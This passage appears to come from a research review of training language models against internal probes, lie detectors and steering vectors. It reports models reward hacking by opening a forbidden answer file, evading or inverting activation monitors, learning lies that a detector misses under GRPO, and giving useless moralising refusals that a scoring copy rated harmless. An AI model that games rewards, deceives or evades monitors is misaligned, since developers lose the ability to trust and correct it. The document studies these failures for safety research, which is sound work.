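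Longer training made both methods worse. The inversion described earlier, in which the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, came after 400 attached updates on Mistral. Fel and colleagues excluded tokens from training once their activations grew to more than twice the usual size, and attached training eventually pushed tokens past this limit. The measured loss could then fall because the penalty no longer applied to those tokens. In the long attached run they tracked only the tokens below the limit, so the 0.30 is weak evidence of exactly how far the ranking reverses. By 1,000 updates, the model replied to a harmful request with a string of broken syllables.

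With the frozen-copy reward, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral after 400 updates and 0.86 on Llama after 1,000, and harm scores stayed at 0.01. The runs succeeded by both measures, but the models now responded to harmful requests with long moralising monologues or chains of refusal phrases, which were useless but which the scoring copy rated as harmless. Mistral answered only 40% of the safe prompts, and Llama only 58%.

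A detached score can also become unreliable because of a superficial property of the text. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes early experiments with simple probes that averaged over a response or used only its last token. These probes were very sensitive to length, and the model easily evaded them as its responses grew longer during training. A probe that gave more weight to the most telling parts of a response was more robust. Removing the attached term therefore eliminates the most direct way to get a misleading score, but the developer still has to find out which kinds of text the probe scores too low.

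### Reward hacking in a number game

In the harmfulness runs, the probe supplied the entire reward. Fel and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. In those runs, the ordinary reward favoured bad behaviour and the probe had to counteract it.

The task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, read the numbers from one file. A second file contained the target, and the instructions told the model not to open it. The prompt gave only an interval containing the target. A correct solution on attempt n earned

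0.8 + 0.2/n

so solving the puzzle at once earned 1.0 and needing two attempts earned 0.9. Opening the forbidden file was an easy way to get the full reward. There was a permitted way too, because the target was always the lowest number in the interval, and the model could learn this from experience. "Honest" solving here therefore means solving without opening the file, and the model may have spotted a pattern in the puzzles rather than become better at hard ones.

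With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts in which the model peeked at the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. Subtracting a score along a random direction made no difference. Discarding the attempts in which the model peeked, so that it never learned from them, worked in only one of three runs. When Fel and colleagues subtracted a score along a direction associated with forbidden file access, peeking almost disappeared within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 96% to 98% by the end. This happened with attached scores, detached scores and scores from a separate frozen model.

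The original probe again fared differently. Fel and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, so guessing gives 0.5. By update 150 it had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 with the attached score, while the other training methods left it at 0.87 to 0.90. Refitted probes scored 0.97 or 0.98 in every case. These figures are averages over three seeds, so they are more reliable than the harmfulness results, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. Balanced accuracy depends on the alarm threshold and AUROC doesn't, so a uniform shift in all scores could sharply lower balanced accuracy without changing AUROC.

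The improvement in behaviour carried over to a task the model had never trained on. In a chess puzzle with a forbidden solution file, the untrained model peeked at the file in 30% of episodes, and the model trained with ordinary GRPO peeked in 99%. Every model trained with the internal score peeked in at most 0.4%, including those whose original probe had become little better than chance. Attached training is unlikely to have merely hidden the peeking from the probe, because file openings can be counted directly.

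The trained model didn't write the fixed answers used to test the probe in the harmfulness study, or the recorded attempts used in Countdown. Using the same material every time makes the comparison clean. But in real use, a monitor has to work on what the trained model writes, and the few harmful answers that remain after training may differ from those in the test set.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

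Some AI safety researchers think that developers should never do this kind of training, or at least not in the obvious way. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), Benson objects that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique (a method for finding out what happens inside a model) eventually degrades the technique. Benson is criticising Goodfire, the interpretability company where Fel and colleagues carried out their study.

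The objection to training against a probe is that the developer may lose an independent check. A developer can train a model to produce good-looking answers and then inspect its internals for hidden problems. But if the inspection tool was also used in training, a clean result could mean either that the problem is gone or that the tool no longer detects it. The developer can tell which by watching the model's behaviour when the problem is an action like opening a file, but when the model lies skilfully, the internal check may be the only evidence available.

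Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. But Byrnes makes an exception for systems in which the reward doesn't directly change what the interpretability tool reads. The exception is modeled on the human brain, where, on Byrnes's account, beliefs and desires are located in different places and are learned in different ways. Believing that a distant friend is suffering can be unpleasant, and the unpleasantness changes what a person wants without changing the belief.

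This is close to the argument for removing the second term of the gradient. Byrnes also added a correction that applies to the first term. If a system deceives in a way that sets off no alarm, the reward will make it do so more often, even though no gradient is making the alarm less accurate. A detached score in a language model also only partly meets Byrnes's condition, because the weights that determine what the model writes also produce the activations that the probe reads. The original probe's AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 suggests that partial separation was enough for 50 updates on small models. Fel and colleagues call it an open question whether it would be enough for a frontier model with a far longer training run.

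Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) accepts much of the criticism, conceding that simply training through a probe makes the probe less effective without fixing the behaviour. It reports better results from a reward probe on a frozen copy of the model, which reduced hallucinations over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning and could still detect them in the trained model. To keep an independent check, Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. The training tools would have to use little compute, while a thorough test before release could use slower and more expressive methods. Goodfire describes this proposal as hypothetical and says it needs extensive testing before anyone uses it on a frontier model. The company was founded to apply interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in whether these methods work.

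Separate tools are only useful if they fail separately, and putting probes on different layers may not achieve this. In the harmfulness runs, the attached loss acted on layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward, so a developer who kept a probe on one of those other layers in reserve would have damaged it too.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "still monitorable" means. After the same kind of attached training, refitted probes score about as well as they did on the untrained model, while the original probe scores close to chance. Libon and colleagues cite the refitted probes to argue that training against interpretability tools need not undermine later monitoring. A critic can cite the original probe to argue that it does. Each is right about the probe they cite, but the scores don't show which one a developer will rely on.

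Refitting the probe is a reasonable solution when the behaviour is visible in the text. The labels describe the answers, so they remain valid when the model changes, and a developer can run the same 1,500 labelled answers through each new version and fit a new probe with little effort. Libon and colleagues found that refitted harmfulness probes also worked on other collections of prompts, with AUROCs of 0.91 or more. But in such cases a separate classifier could do much of the same job by reading the text, without using the model's internals.

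Refitting helps less when nobody can label the behaviour that matters. A developer worried about spontaneous lying has to fit the probe on lies they asked the model to tell, and hope that it generalises. In Libon and colleagues' experiments, it generalised poorly even before any training against probes. Their dishonesty probes, fitted on instructed lies, scored 0.99 on similar examples but only 0.73 on MASK. After training, the MASK score was 0.72 or 0.69, depending on the type of probe they had trained against. The near-perfect score on familiar examples did not reveal this weakness, so a good refitted score after training does not show that the probe works on unlabelled cases.

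Constant refitting might also eventually leave no linear direction that a probe can use, because the model is trained against each new probe rather than against one fixed direction. The harmfulness runs show at most a mild version of this effect. When Libon and colleagues fitted a new linear probe from scratch after every update, a refitted probe still reached 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama at its best layer, although some later layers became harder to read. Those runs lasted only 50 updates. In a small artificial network that Fel and colleagues trained for thousands of steps, frequent refitting did drive the information into a form that linear probes could not read.

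Banning training against probes would not entirely remove the pressure. Fel and colleagues point out that developers already adjust rewards and settings when they notice a model cheating. If they use a probe to detect cheating and keep adjusting until it detects none, they are selecting for models that the probe doesn't flag. This pressure is far weaker than a gradient's, but it applies to every tool whose results influence the next training run.

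## What happens inside the model when a probe stops working

When the original probe loses accuracy, training may have removed the concept from the activations or only changed how they represent it. The probe's score isn't enough to determine which happened.

The problem is older than today's language models. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race. A second classifier, the adversary, was trained to predict race from the network's internal representation, while the network learned to make it fail. The adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. But a new classifier of the same design, trained afterwards on the same data, reached 56.0%. When the network's task was instead to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, a new classifier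 reached 63.1%.

Without an adversary, the figures were 64.5% and 71.5%, so adversarial training had removed some of the information, but less than the adversary's score suggested. The adversary kept learning throughout, much like a probe that a developer updates during training. A low score from such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone, and the developer has to fit a new probe from scratch to check.

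### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues turn this check into five levels. Each level lets the developer change one more part of the original monitor:

| Level | What may change | What a failure shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the probe | Nothing | The old weights no longer separate the cases | Whether a new probe would work |
| Refit it linearly | The weights | The new linear probe finds no usable direction at this layer | Whether the concept survives in a nonlinear form |
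| Refit it nonlinearly | Also the type of probe | This kind of reader cannot find the concept at this layer | Whether a larger reader, more data or another layer would help |
| Read another layer | Also the layer | The concept is not readable there either | Whether the layers nobody tested still carry it |
| Use another model | Also the model | The other model cannot detect the concept in the input or output | What the original model represents internally |

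If a probe works on held-out examples, the model's activations must contain the information it needs. A failure is less informative, because the cause may be the probe itself or a shortage of labelled data. Success with another model also proves little about the original one, because a separate classifier might easily recognise a harmful answer from its text even if no probe could find harmfulness in the activations of the model that wrote it.

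None of the levels measures behaviour, because a network can represent something without using it. A model may have to recognise a request as harmful before it can refuse it, so a developer would not want to erase that recognition. The levels also don't cover deliberate attacks. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that activation monitors reliable on ordinary inputs have failed on inputs optimised against them.

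### The concept moves to another direction

Fel and colleagues studied the internal changes with Waterbirds, an image benchmark for telling waterbirds from landbirds. In their version, all the waterbirds in the 2,066 training images appeared on water and all the landbirds on land, so a model could get every training example right by looking only at the background. The test images exposed this shortcut by showing both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. With ordinary training, the image model DINOv2 got only 51.6% right on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

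To discourage a bird classifier from relying on the background, researchers estimated the direction along which the network represented it, using 64 birds each shown on two backgrounds. They then penalised the classifier for depending on that direction. Several versions of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%. But when they penalised only the original direction, the network began to represent the background along a different one, where the penalty had no effect. Without a penalty, the direction barely moved. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps kept the penalty aligned with it and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

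A simple linear network shows why this happens so quickly. Suppose that its prediction depends on an unwanted feature with coefficient β, and that the developer blocks the direction carrying the feature. The coefficient drops to zero, so the prediction errors now vary with the feature. Training responds by writing the feature into directions that the output layer still reads. For squared error, if the feature is independent of the others, the first training step restores a coefficient of

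η × k² × β

where η is the step size and k is the length of the output layer's remaining weight vector. If β is 2, η is 0.1 and k is 1, the first step restores 0.2, a tenth of the original dependence. Blocking the old direction perfectly would not prevent this, because the feature still helps with the task.

Probes can also fail without any penalty in training. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes for four concepts on two language models and reused them after routine updates. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. The median losses were small, between 0.04 and 0.06, but nearly 14% of the tests after fine-tuning ended with an AUROC below 0.70. These percentages come from many probes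 tested on a handful of fine-tuned versions of two models, so they are not general failure rates.

The concept had mostly moved rather than disappeared. In the cases that Duan rechecked, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Recovering half the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient criterion, but the average recovery in the privacy and harmfulness tests was nearly complete.

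*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a more severe version of the same drift. The performance of probes matched to a model fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, although the information remained fully recoverable. Rotating the activations back restored only about half of the lost performance. Restoring all of it also required stretching or skewing the activation space, though only along a few dozen dimensions.

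It is unclear how fragile a given concept is. Duan's most stable probes used XSTest, a set of dangerous prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. These probes lost 0.05 or more in only 8% of tests, compared with 57% for probes that detect personal information. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary XSTest probes clearly lost accuracy after fine-tuning on refusals. Describing each activation relative to a set of reference examples, instead of using its raw numbers, reduced the loss. The two studies used different models and training data, so a probe that holds up in one setting may still need checking in another.

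### How a ranking turns upside down

A ranking inversion can arise from the same kind of movement. Suppose that every safe answer scores −0.5 on the original probe, every harmful answer scores +1, and the alarm goes off above zero. A developer then trains the model on harmful prompts only, with the attached loss max(0, 1 + score), until the harmful answers reach −1. In this example the safe answers stay where they are:

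| Harmful answers | Safe answers | Alarm on harmful answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.5 | Yes | 1 |
| −0.25 | −0.5 | No | 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | No | 0 |

The alarm fails first, while the probe's scores still rank every harmful answer above every safe one. The scores then become useless for ranking, and finally every harmful answer scores below every safe one. Training pushes the scores of harmful answers below the typical safe score of −0.5 because the loss has a target of −1.

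Refitting the probe would fix this. Reversing the old score and subtracting 0.75 gives +0.25 for harmful answers and −0.25 for safe ones, so the alarm works again. The information was available throughout, and only the direction of the difference changed. In a real model, scores vary within each group, so the AUROC would fall gradually instead of jumping from 1 to 0.5 to 0.

The ranking changes in this example because training lowers the harmful scores more than the safe ones. If both fell equally, the alarm would still fail, but the ranking would stay the same. Something closer to this happened with the frozen probes of Libon and colleagues, who trained on both harmful and harmless prompts. Fel and colleagues applied the loss only to harmful prompts, which makes uneven changes more likely. This could explain the AUROC of 0.30 in their long run on Mistral-7B, but that has not been established.

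### A direction can move without breaking the probe

A developer can't reliably detect a failing probe by measuring how far the concept's direction has rotated. In one of the Mistral-7B runs with a detached reward, the difference between the average harmful and safe activations rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. The attached runs on the same model damaged the probe far more, although their rotations were only slightly larger, at up to 62 degrees.

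A probe can stay accurate even when training rotates the average difference between the activations for harmful and safe answers. Suppose that each activation has two numbers and the probe reads only the first. Harmful and safe answers initially differ by (2, 0) on average, and training changes the difference to (2, 2.4), a rotation of 50 degrees. The gap in the first number is still 2, so the probe is just as accurate if the scores within each group vary as much as before.

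In practice, probes often leave out part of the difference between two groups' average activations. A probe fitted to separate the groups gives less weight to activation values that vary a lot for other reasons, even if the groups also differ on them. The direction that best detects a concept can therefore be quite different from the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes.

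The sycophancy experiments are another case where the original direction mostly survived. Fel and colleagues trained the language model OLMo-3-7B with DPO on about 125,000 preference pairs. This training normally makes the model more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, even though an automated judge rated fewer than 1% of the training examples as sycophantic. They added a penalty to keep a sycophancy direction from influencing which answer the model preferred. The best version kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO and preserved the gains in general ability.

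In the run where monitoring was tracked, the original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a newly fitted linear probe stayed at 1 throughout. The test was fairly easy because it used template replies in which the model either apologised and gave in or said that it stood by its answer. A perfect score on these doesn't show that a probe would recognise subtler flattery, and the results come from a single run.

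### The concept disappears from the layer

In other Waterbirds runs, the background became harder to read by any method. Whether this happened depended on a small difference between two penalties. One used the slope of the classifier's output along the background direction:

penalty = slope²

The other multiplied the slope by the activation's position along that direction:

penalty = (slope × position)²

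The slope penalty falls only if the classifier becomes less sensitive to the background. The product penalty also falls if the network moves all its activations towards zero along the background direction, which removes the information that the probe reads. The original direction's AUROC stayed near 1 with the slope penalty, but with the product penalty it fell almost to chance on DINOv2, and activations for water and land backgrounds largely merged.

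Newly fitted probes also did worse. In the runs that tracked them over time, the AUROC of both linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84. The nonlinear probe never beat the linear one by more than 0.02, so there was little sign that the missing information remained in nonlinear form. Much of the information was lost, but an AUROC of 0.84 is far from complete erasure. Under the same penalty, a linear probe could still read the background in ResNet-50, another image network.

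The damage again depends on whether training can change the activations through the penalty. When Fel and colleagues treated the position as a constant in the gradient, the original probe on DINOv2 remained accurate. As they let more of the gradient through, the probe stayed accurate up to a critical point and then failed abruptly. It failed sooner when the penalty was stronger. Attached and detached scores differ in the same way, but here the penalty is on what a classifier uses rather than on what a model writes.

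Proving that a concept has completely disappeared is hard because a better probe might still find it. The evidence is strongest near the end of a network. If a probe more powerful than all the remaining layers together can't find the concept even with plenty of data, those layers probably can't use it either.

Erasure can also happen without visible loss of ability. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes training that pulled a model's activations towards a simplified reconstruction of themselves. Freshly trained probes lost accuracy at every strength tested, but the model's perplexity did not change, so a developer who checked only the quality of its text would have missed the loss.

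### The concept survives in a nonlinear form

LEACE, a method that edits activations so that two groups have the same average, produced the result that looks most like erasure. Fel and colleagues applied it to the background at layer 9 of DINOv2. The original linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a refitted one reached only 0.59, so a developer relying on linear probes might have concluded that the background had been erased. A nonlinear probe at the same layer still scored above 0.98.

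Two groups can have identical averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that each image produces two numbers, a and b:

| Background | Half of the images (a, b) | The other half (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Water | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Land | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Both groups average (0, 0), and any weighted sum of a and b has an AUROC of 0.5. But the product a × b is 1 for every water image and −1 for every land image, so the background is encoded in how a and b vary together. LEACE makes the averages equal but can leave this pattern in place.

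Later layers can make the pattern linear again. For example, |a + b| − |a − b| equals 2 for water and −2 for land, and a standard network layer can calculate absolute values. In DINOv2, both linear readers worked again within two layers of the edit. A developer who checked only layer 9 with linear probes would have missed information that the rest of the network could still use.

Repeated erasure can make a network depend on a nonlinear code, as happened in the small artificial network mentioned earlier. Fel and colleagues tried to erase an unwanted input from that network by removing a direction that they regularly recalculated. When they recalculated it every 20 steps or less often, the network had time to rebuild a linear version of the input, and a new linear probe could explain at least 90% of the input's variation. When they recalculated it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe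 explained almost nothing, but a nonlinear one explained 99%.

Right after a new erasure, the network's accuracy was 0.80. The best possible accuracy without the input was about 0.65, so the network was still using it. The switching point is not a fixed number of steps. In a similar experiment with five random seeds, recalculating every 20 steps also produced the nonlinear form after several hundred steps. After the nonlinear layer above the erasure was removed, the information was still present but the network could no longer use it, and accuracy fell to chance.

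The language models show little sign of this so far. In the harmfulness runs, nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than refitted linear ones, about the same advantage as in a model trained without a penalty on harm.

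## Lie detectors in preference learning

A lie detector can also mislead a developer if training changes which lies a model tells, because a detector that still catches the old lies may miss most of the new ones. Cundy and Gleave studied this in preference learning, where a model learns from labellers' choices between pairs of answers. They used a lie detector to help label the pairs, rather than as a direct loss or reward.

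Experts can recognise lies, but having them check every answer would cost too much, and ordinary labellers may prefer a plausible lie to an unwelcome truth. The developer therefore runs a lie detector on every answer, sends the flagged ones to experts and leaves the rest to ordinary labellers. Cundy and Gleave call this Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). The model still has an incentive to lie, because a lie that the detector misses gets the best rating.

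### The data and the labellers

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each has background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's AI assistant has a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. One answer describes the incident and the other denies it. An answer counted as deceptive if it directly contradicted the background information, so nobody had to guess what the model believed.

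They used 5% of the examples to fit the detector and set its alarm threshold, and kept another 5% for testing. Simulated labellers then compared the answers in the other 58,500 pairs. An undetected lie was worth 2 to them, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that they preferred the lie was

P(lie preferred) = exp(value of lie) / [exp(value of lie) + exp(value of truth)]

This comes to 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one.

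The detector always read a frozen copy of the original model, so training could affect its score only by changing what the model wrote.

### How often the trained models lied

DPO trained the model directly on the labelled pairs. For GRPO, Cundy and Gleave first fitted a reward model to the same pairs, then used it to score new answers that the model wrote during training. They used GPT-4o to measure how many of the final models' answers were deceptive, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

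The GRPO models mentioned earlier, which lied in more than 85% of their answers, were trained with detectors that caught less than about 70% of the lies in the dataset. When the detector caught over 80% of the lies, GRPO models lied in less than 25% of their answers. The deception rate of DPO models rose gradually as the detector got worse, and exceeded 25% only when the detector was unrealistically poor. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary by FAR.AI, the nonprofit where Cundy and Gleave did this work, gives a maximum of 65% for DPO.

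The original model already lied in 22% of its answers, so a rate just under 25% is not an improvement. DPO had mainly kept the labellers' preference for lies from making the model much worse. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, DPO models lied in fewer than 10% of their answers.

Cundy and Gleave looked at the detector's scores for three of the trained models on the same 100 prompts:

| Training method | Lies caught during labelling | Answers that were lies | Detector scores after training |
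|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% | Almost all below the alarm threshold, but many well above those of honest answers |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | Similar to those of honest answers |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | Clearly raised, although most answers were truthful |

A developer who checked the first model with the detector used in its training would see few alarms and might conclude that it was honest. Lowering the threshold would expose many of its lies but also cause more false alarms. On the DPO model, a lower threshold would mostly flag truthful answers.

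### Why it matters where the answers come from

Suppose that a detector catches 80% of the lies in a dataset and never flags a truthful answer. The following invented example applies it to 100 answers from each of three sources:

| Source of the answers | Lies | Share of lies caught | Lies that pass | Lies among all passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 50 | 80% | 10 | 10 of 60 (17%) |
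| A model trained on fixed pairs | 20 | 80% | 4 | 4 of 84 (5%) |
| A model trained on its own new answers | 90 | 10% | 81 | 81 of 91 (89%) |

Every row uses the same detector. It catches 80% of the lies in the dataset, but it can catch a much smaller share of the lies from a model that has learned to tell different ones.

Lying indiscriminately would not pay under these labels. If the detector catches a share c of lies, the average lie is worth

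2 × (1 − c) − 1 × c = 2 − 3c

If the detector catches 80% of lies (c = 80%), a lie earns an average reward of −0.4, compared with 1 for the truth. Indiscriminate lying earns more than honesty only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. The GRPO models that lied despite much better detectors must therefore have learned to favour lies that their detectors missed.

GRPO makes this easy because it compares several new answers to the same question. Cundy and Gleave used groups of eight. Suppose a group contains four truthful answers, three detected lies and one undetected lie, and the reward model's values match the labellers' exactly. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 1.11, so the undetected lie scores +1.46, each truthful answer +0.56 and each detected lie −1.24. Training makes the undetected lie more likely, so similar lies appear more often in later groups.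 Once a group consists of four truthful answers and four undetected lies, the lies score +1 and the truthful answers −1, and training starts to make truthful answers less likely.

DPO trains on fixed pairs, so it never uses those later groups. In 100 pairs labelled with the same detector, 20 contain an undetected lie, and labellers prefer the lie in about 15 of them. They also prefer the lie in about 10 of the 80 pairs where the detector caught it. Labellers therefore prefer the truth in roughly three quarters of the pairs, and the model has only one example per question for learning which lies succeed. The DPO models' deception rates roughly followed the share of pairs in which labellers preferred the lie. Cundy and Gleave take this as a sign that DPO may have learned how often labellers preferred lies without learning which lies the detector missed.

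Cundy and Gleave's comparison doesn't prove that sampling caused the difference in deception, because DPO and GRPO also have different losses and only GRPO used a reward model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated some of these factors by running DPO on answers the model produced during training. On a set of maths problems, DPO with fixed answers raised a Llama model's accuracy from 47% to 54%. GRPO and the versions of DPO with fresh answers all reached between 57% and 59%, even when the model generating the answers was updated only every 100 steps. The study measured task performance rather than honesty, but the result makes sampling the likelier explanation. A developer who runs DPO on freshly sampled answers shouldn't count on the low deception rates that Cundy and Gleave found with fixed pairs.

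Penalising a model for what a monitor reads in its written reasoning carries a similar risk, because it can reduce the visible signs of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. For this reason, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) recommends training without direct feedback from the monitor.

### Detector accuracy and the KL penalty

A more accurate detector makes GRPO safer partly because it leaves the reward model fewer undetected lies to learn from. Among the 58,500 labelled pairs, a detector that catches 70% of lies misses 17,550, and one that catches 99% misses 585. With only 585 examples, the reward model has trouble distinguishing undetected lies from detected ones, so GRPO can exploit the difference less.

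The detection rate at which GRPO produces honest models also depends on the reward model. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the exact value of each answer instead of only the labellers' choices, GRPO needed a more accurate detector to produce them. A developer who improves the reward model may therefore need to improve the detector too.

When the detector caught about 68% of lies, strengthening the KL penalty cut GRPO's deception rate from as much as 95% to about 25%. The penalty kept the model close to a fairly honest starting point, where it was less likely to discover lies that earned a high reward. With very weak penalties, the answers also became repetitive and formulaic. The penalty mattered much less for GRPO when the detector caught about 90% of lies, and it made no significant difference to DPO. Cundy and Gleave doubt that frontier developers could use such a strong penalty,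 because reasoning models tend to be trained with ever weaker ones.

### Larger models

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and on a range of smaller Qwen models. It trained them with a close relative of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The decline with size was robust only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies.

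The 14% is possible even with a detector that catches 99% of lies, because the 99% refers to lies in the dataset, and because Hollinsworth and colleagues measured undetected deception at one fixed alarm threshold for all models. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the same threshold caught about 80% of the dataset's lies.

Larger models also started out more honest. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%, partly because small models often invented facts. In a statistical analysis, how deceptive a model was just before reinforcement learning predicted the final result about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the improvement with size is not all due to better detection. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models preferred undetected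 lies more strongly.

The measured increase in deception also depended on the instructions given to the judge, GPT-4o. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared Cundy and Gleave's instructions with stricter ones that also covered misleading omissions. With the original instructions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's deception rate was 23.5% before training and 57.5% after training with a detector that caught 70% of lies. With the stricter instructions, the rates were 30% and 74%. The verdicts differed on 33 of the trained model's answers, and a person who labelled these without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter one on 28. The original instructions had therefore led GPT-4o to underestimate how much training increased deception.

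### Detectors fitted to different data

The method was most sensitive to a mismatch between the data used to fit the detector and the data used to train the model. At a threshold that caught 90% of lies, a detector fitted to DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried detectors fitted to other collections of true and false statements. These detectors flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest Llama answers and 43% to 67% of honest Qwen answers.

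The trained models were about as honest with the mismatched Qwen detectors as with the matched one, so the main effect of the mismatch was to give experts more honest answers to review. Out of 10,000 honest answers, they would have to review 30 with the best Llama detector but at least 4,300 with the Qwen ones. A similar problem arose when the detector was fitted to answers written by other models but had to label the model's own. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector set to catch a high share of lies also flagged more than half of all truthful answers.

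A cheaper version of SOLiD skips the expert reviews and rejects every flagged answer. It produced about as much undetected deception as the original, even in a test where the detector wrongly flagged roughly half of the honest answers. Cundy and Gleave had seen a hint in preliminary runs that false alarms might make models trained this way more deceptive, but Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce it.

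It is less clear whether the detector works on lies that nobody asked for. When Hollinsworth and colleagues had the models write their own deceptive answers, more than 90% of the lies came from prompts that told the model to deceive, and the detector caught these well. It flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% on the 70-billion-parameter one. The overall AUROCs were still high, at 0.94 and 0.98, because spontaneous lies were so rare in the test. However, many of the spontaneous lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so mislabeling may explain part of the low detection rate.

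Some detectors may also have learned something that merely accompanies lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) fitted a detector to DolusChat and tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It performed well on falsehoods that the model told while playing characters such as a flat-earther, with an AUROC of about 0.90. They then asked simple questions with a formatting instruction, such as to put the answer in square brackets, and compared the detector's scores for a correct answer that broke the instruction and a wrong one that followed it. The AUROC fell to 0.03, which means the detector almost always rated the correct answer as more deceptive.

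This test is artificial, but such inversions also occur outside DolusChat. EleutherAI, a research group, tested five linear probes in a lie-detection contest, and each gave inverted rankings on at least one dataset unlike its training data. Cundy and Gleave recommend using SOLiD only with detectors that catch more than 90% of lies in the relevant kind of data.

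## Steering directions that reverse between inference and training

Developers can use a direction in activation space to change a model's behaviour as well as to monitor it. In *inference steering*, they add a vector to the activations at one layer while the model writes:

h′ = h + α × v

The vector v is often the difference between the model's mean activations on answers that show some behaviour and on answers that don't, and α sets how strongly the vector is applied. A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α should weaken it. The weights never change, so the effect ends when the developer stops adding the vector.

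Researchers also use steering to check whether a direction influences a behaviour or only correlates with it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds a candidate sycophancy direction, checks that steering along it can both increase and decrease sycophancy, and then uses it to judge which training datasets may be making models sycophantic. That last use needs a separate test because Wang and colleagues found a reversal between inference and training. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that even at inference, the standard vector pushed models the wrong way at most layers for three of four behaviours.

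### Adding an unwanted trait during training

*Preventative steering* aims to stop a model from learning a trait from bad training data by pushing it *towards* that trait during fine-tuning. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in their work on persona vectors, which represent traits such as malice, sycophancy and hallucination. As *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, the developer prompts a model to answer questions with the trait and with its opposite, and uses the difference between the mean activations as the vector. The developer adds this vector throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

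*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Runjin Chen and Arditi, 2025) compared the two kinds of steering on a small Qwen model taught 1,000 recent facts. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 93% accuracy on the new facts but made the model hallucinate more. Subtracting the hallucination vector at inference brought hallucination back to its original level but reduced accuracy to 37%. Adding the vector during training reduced hallucination just as much and left accuracy at 79%, with general knowledge intact.

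### The reversal in three Qwen3.5 models

Wang and colleagues adapted preventative steering for Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. They took the steering vector from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each model answered 1,400 requests twice, once sycophantically and once independently. The requests included bad plans, false premises and unsupported accusations that a sycophantic model would endorse. For each feature, they averaged its five strongest activations in each answer. They chose the feature with the largest average difference between the two kinds of answer.

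In the 2B model, adding the feature's vector at inference on new prompts turned 128 of 146 independent answers sycophantic (87.7%), and subtracting it turned 109 of 190 sycophantic answers objective (57.4%). The effect was weaker in the 9B model, but adding the vector still made more than half of the independent answers sycophantic.

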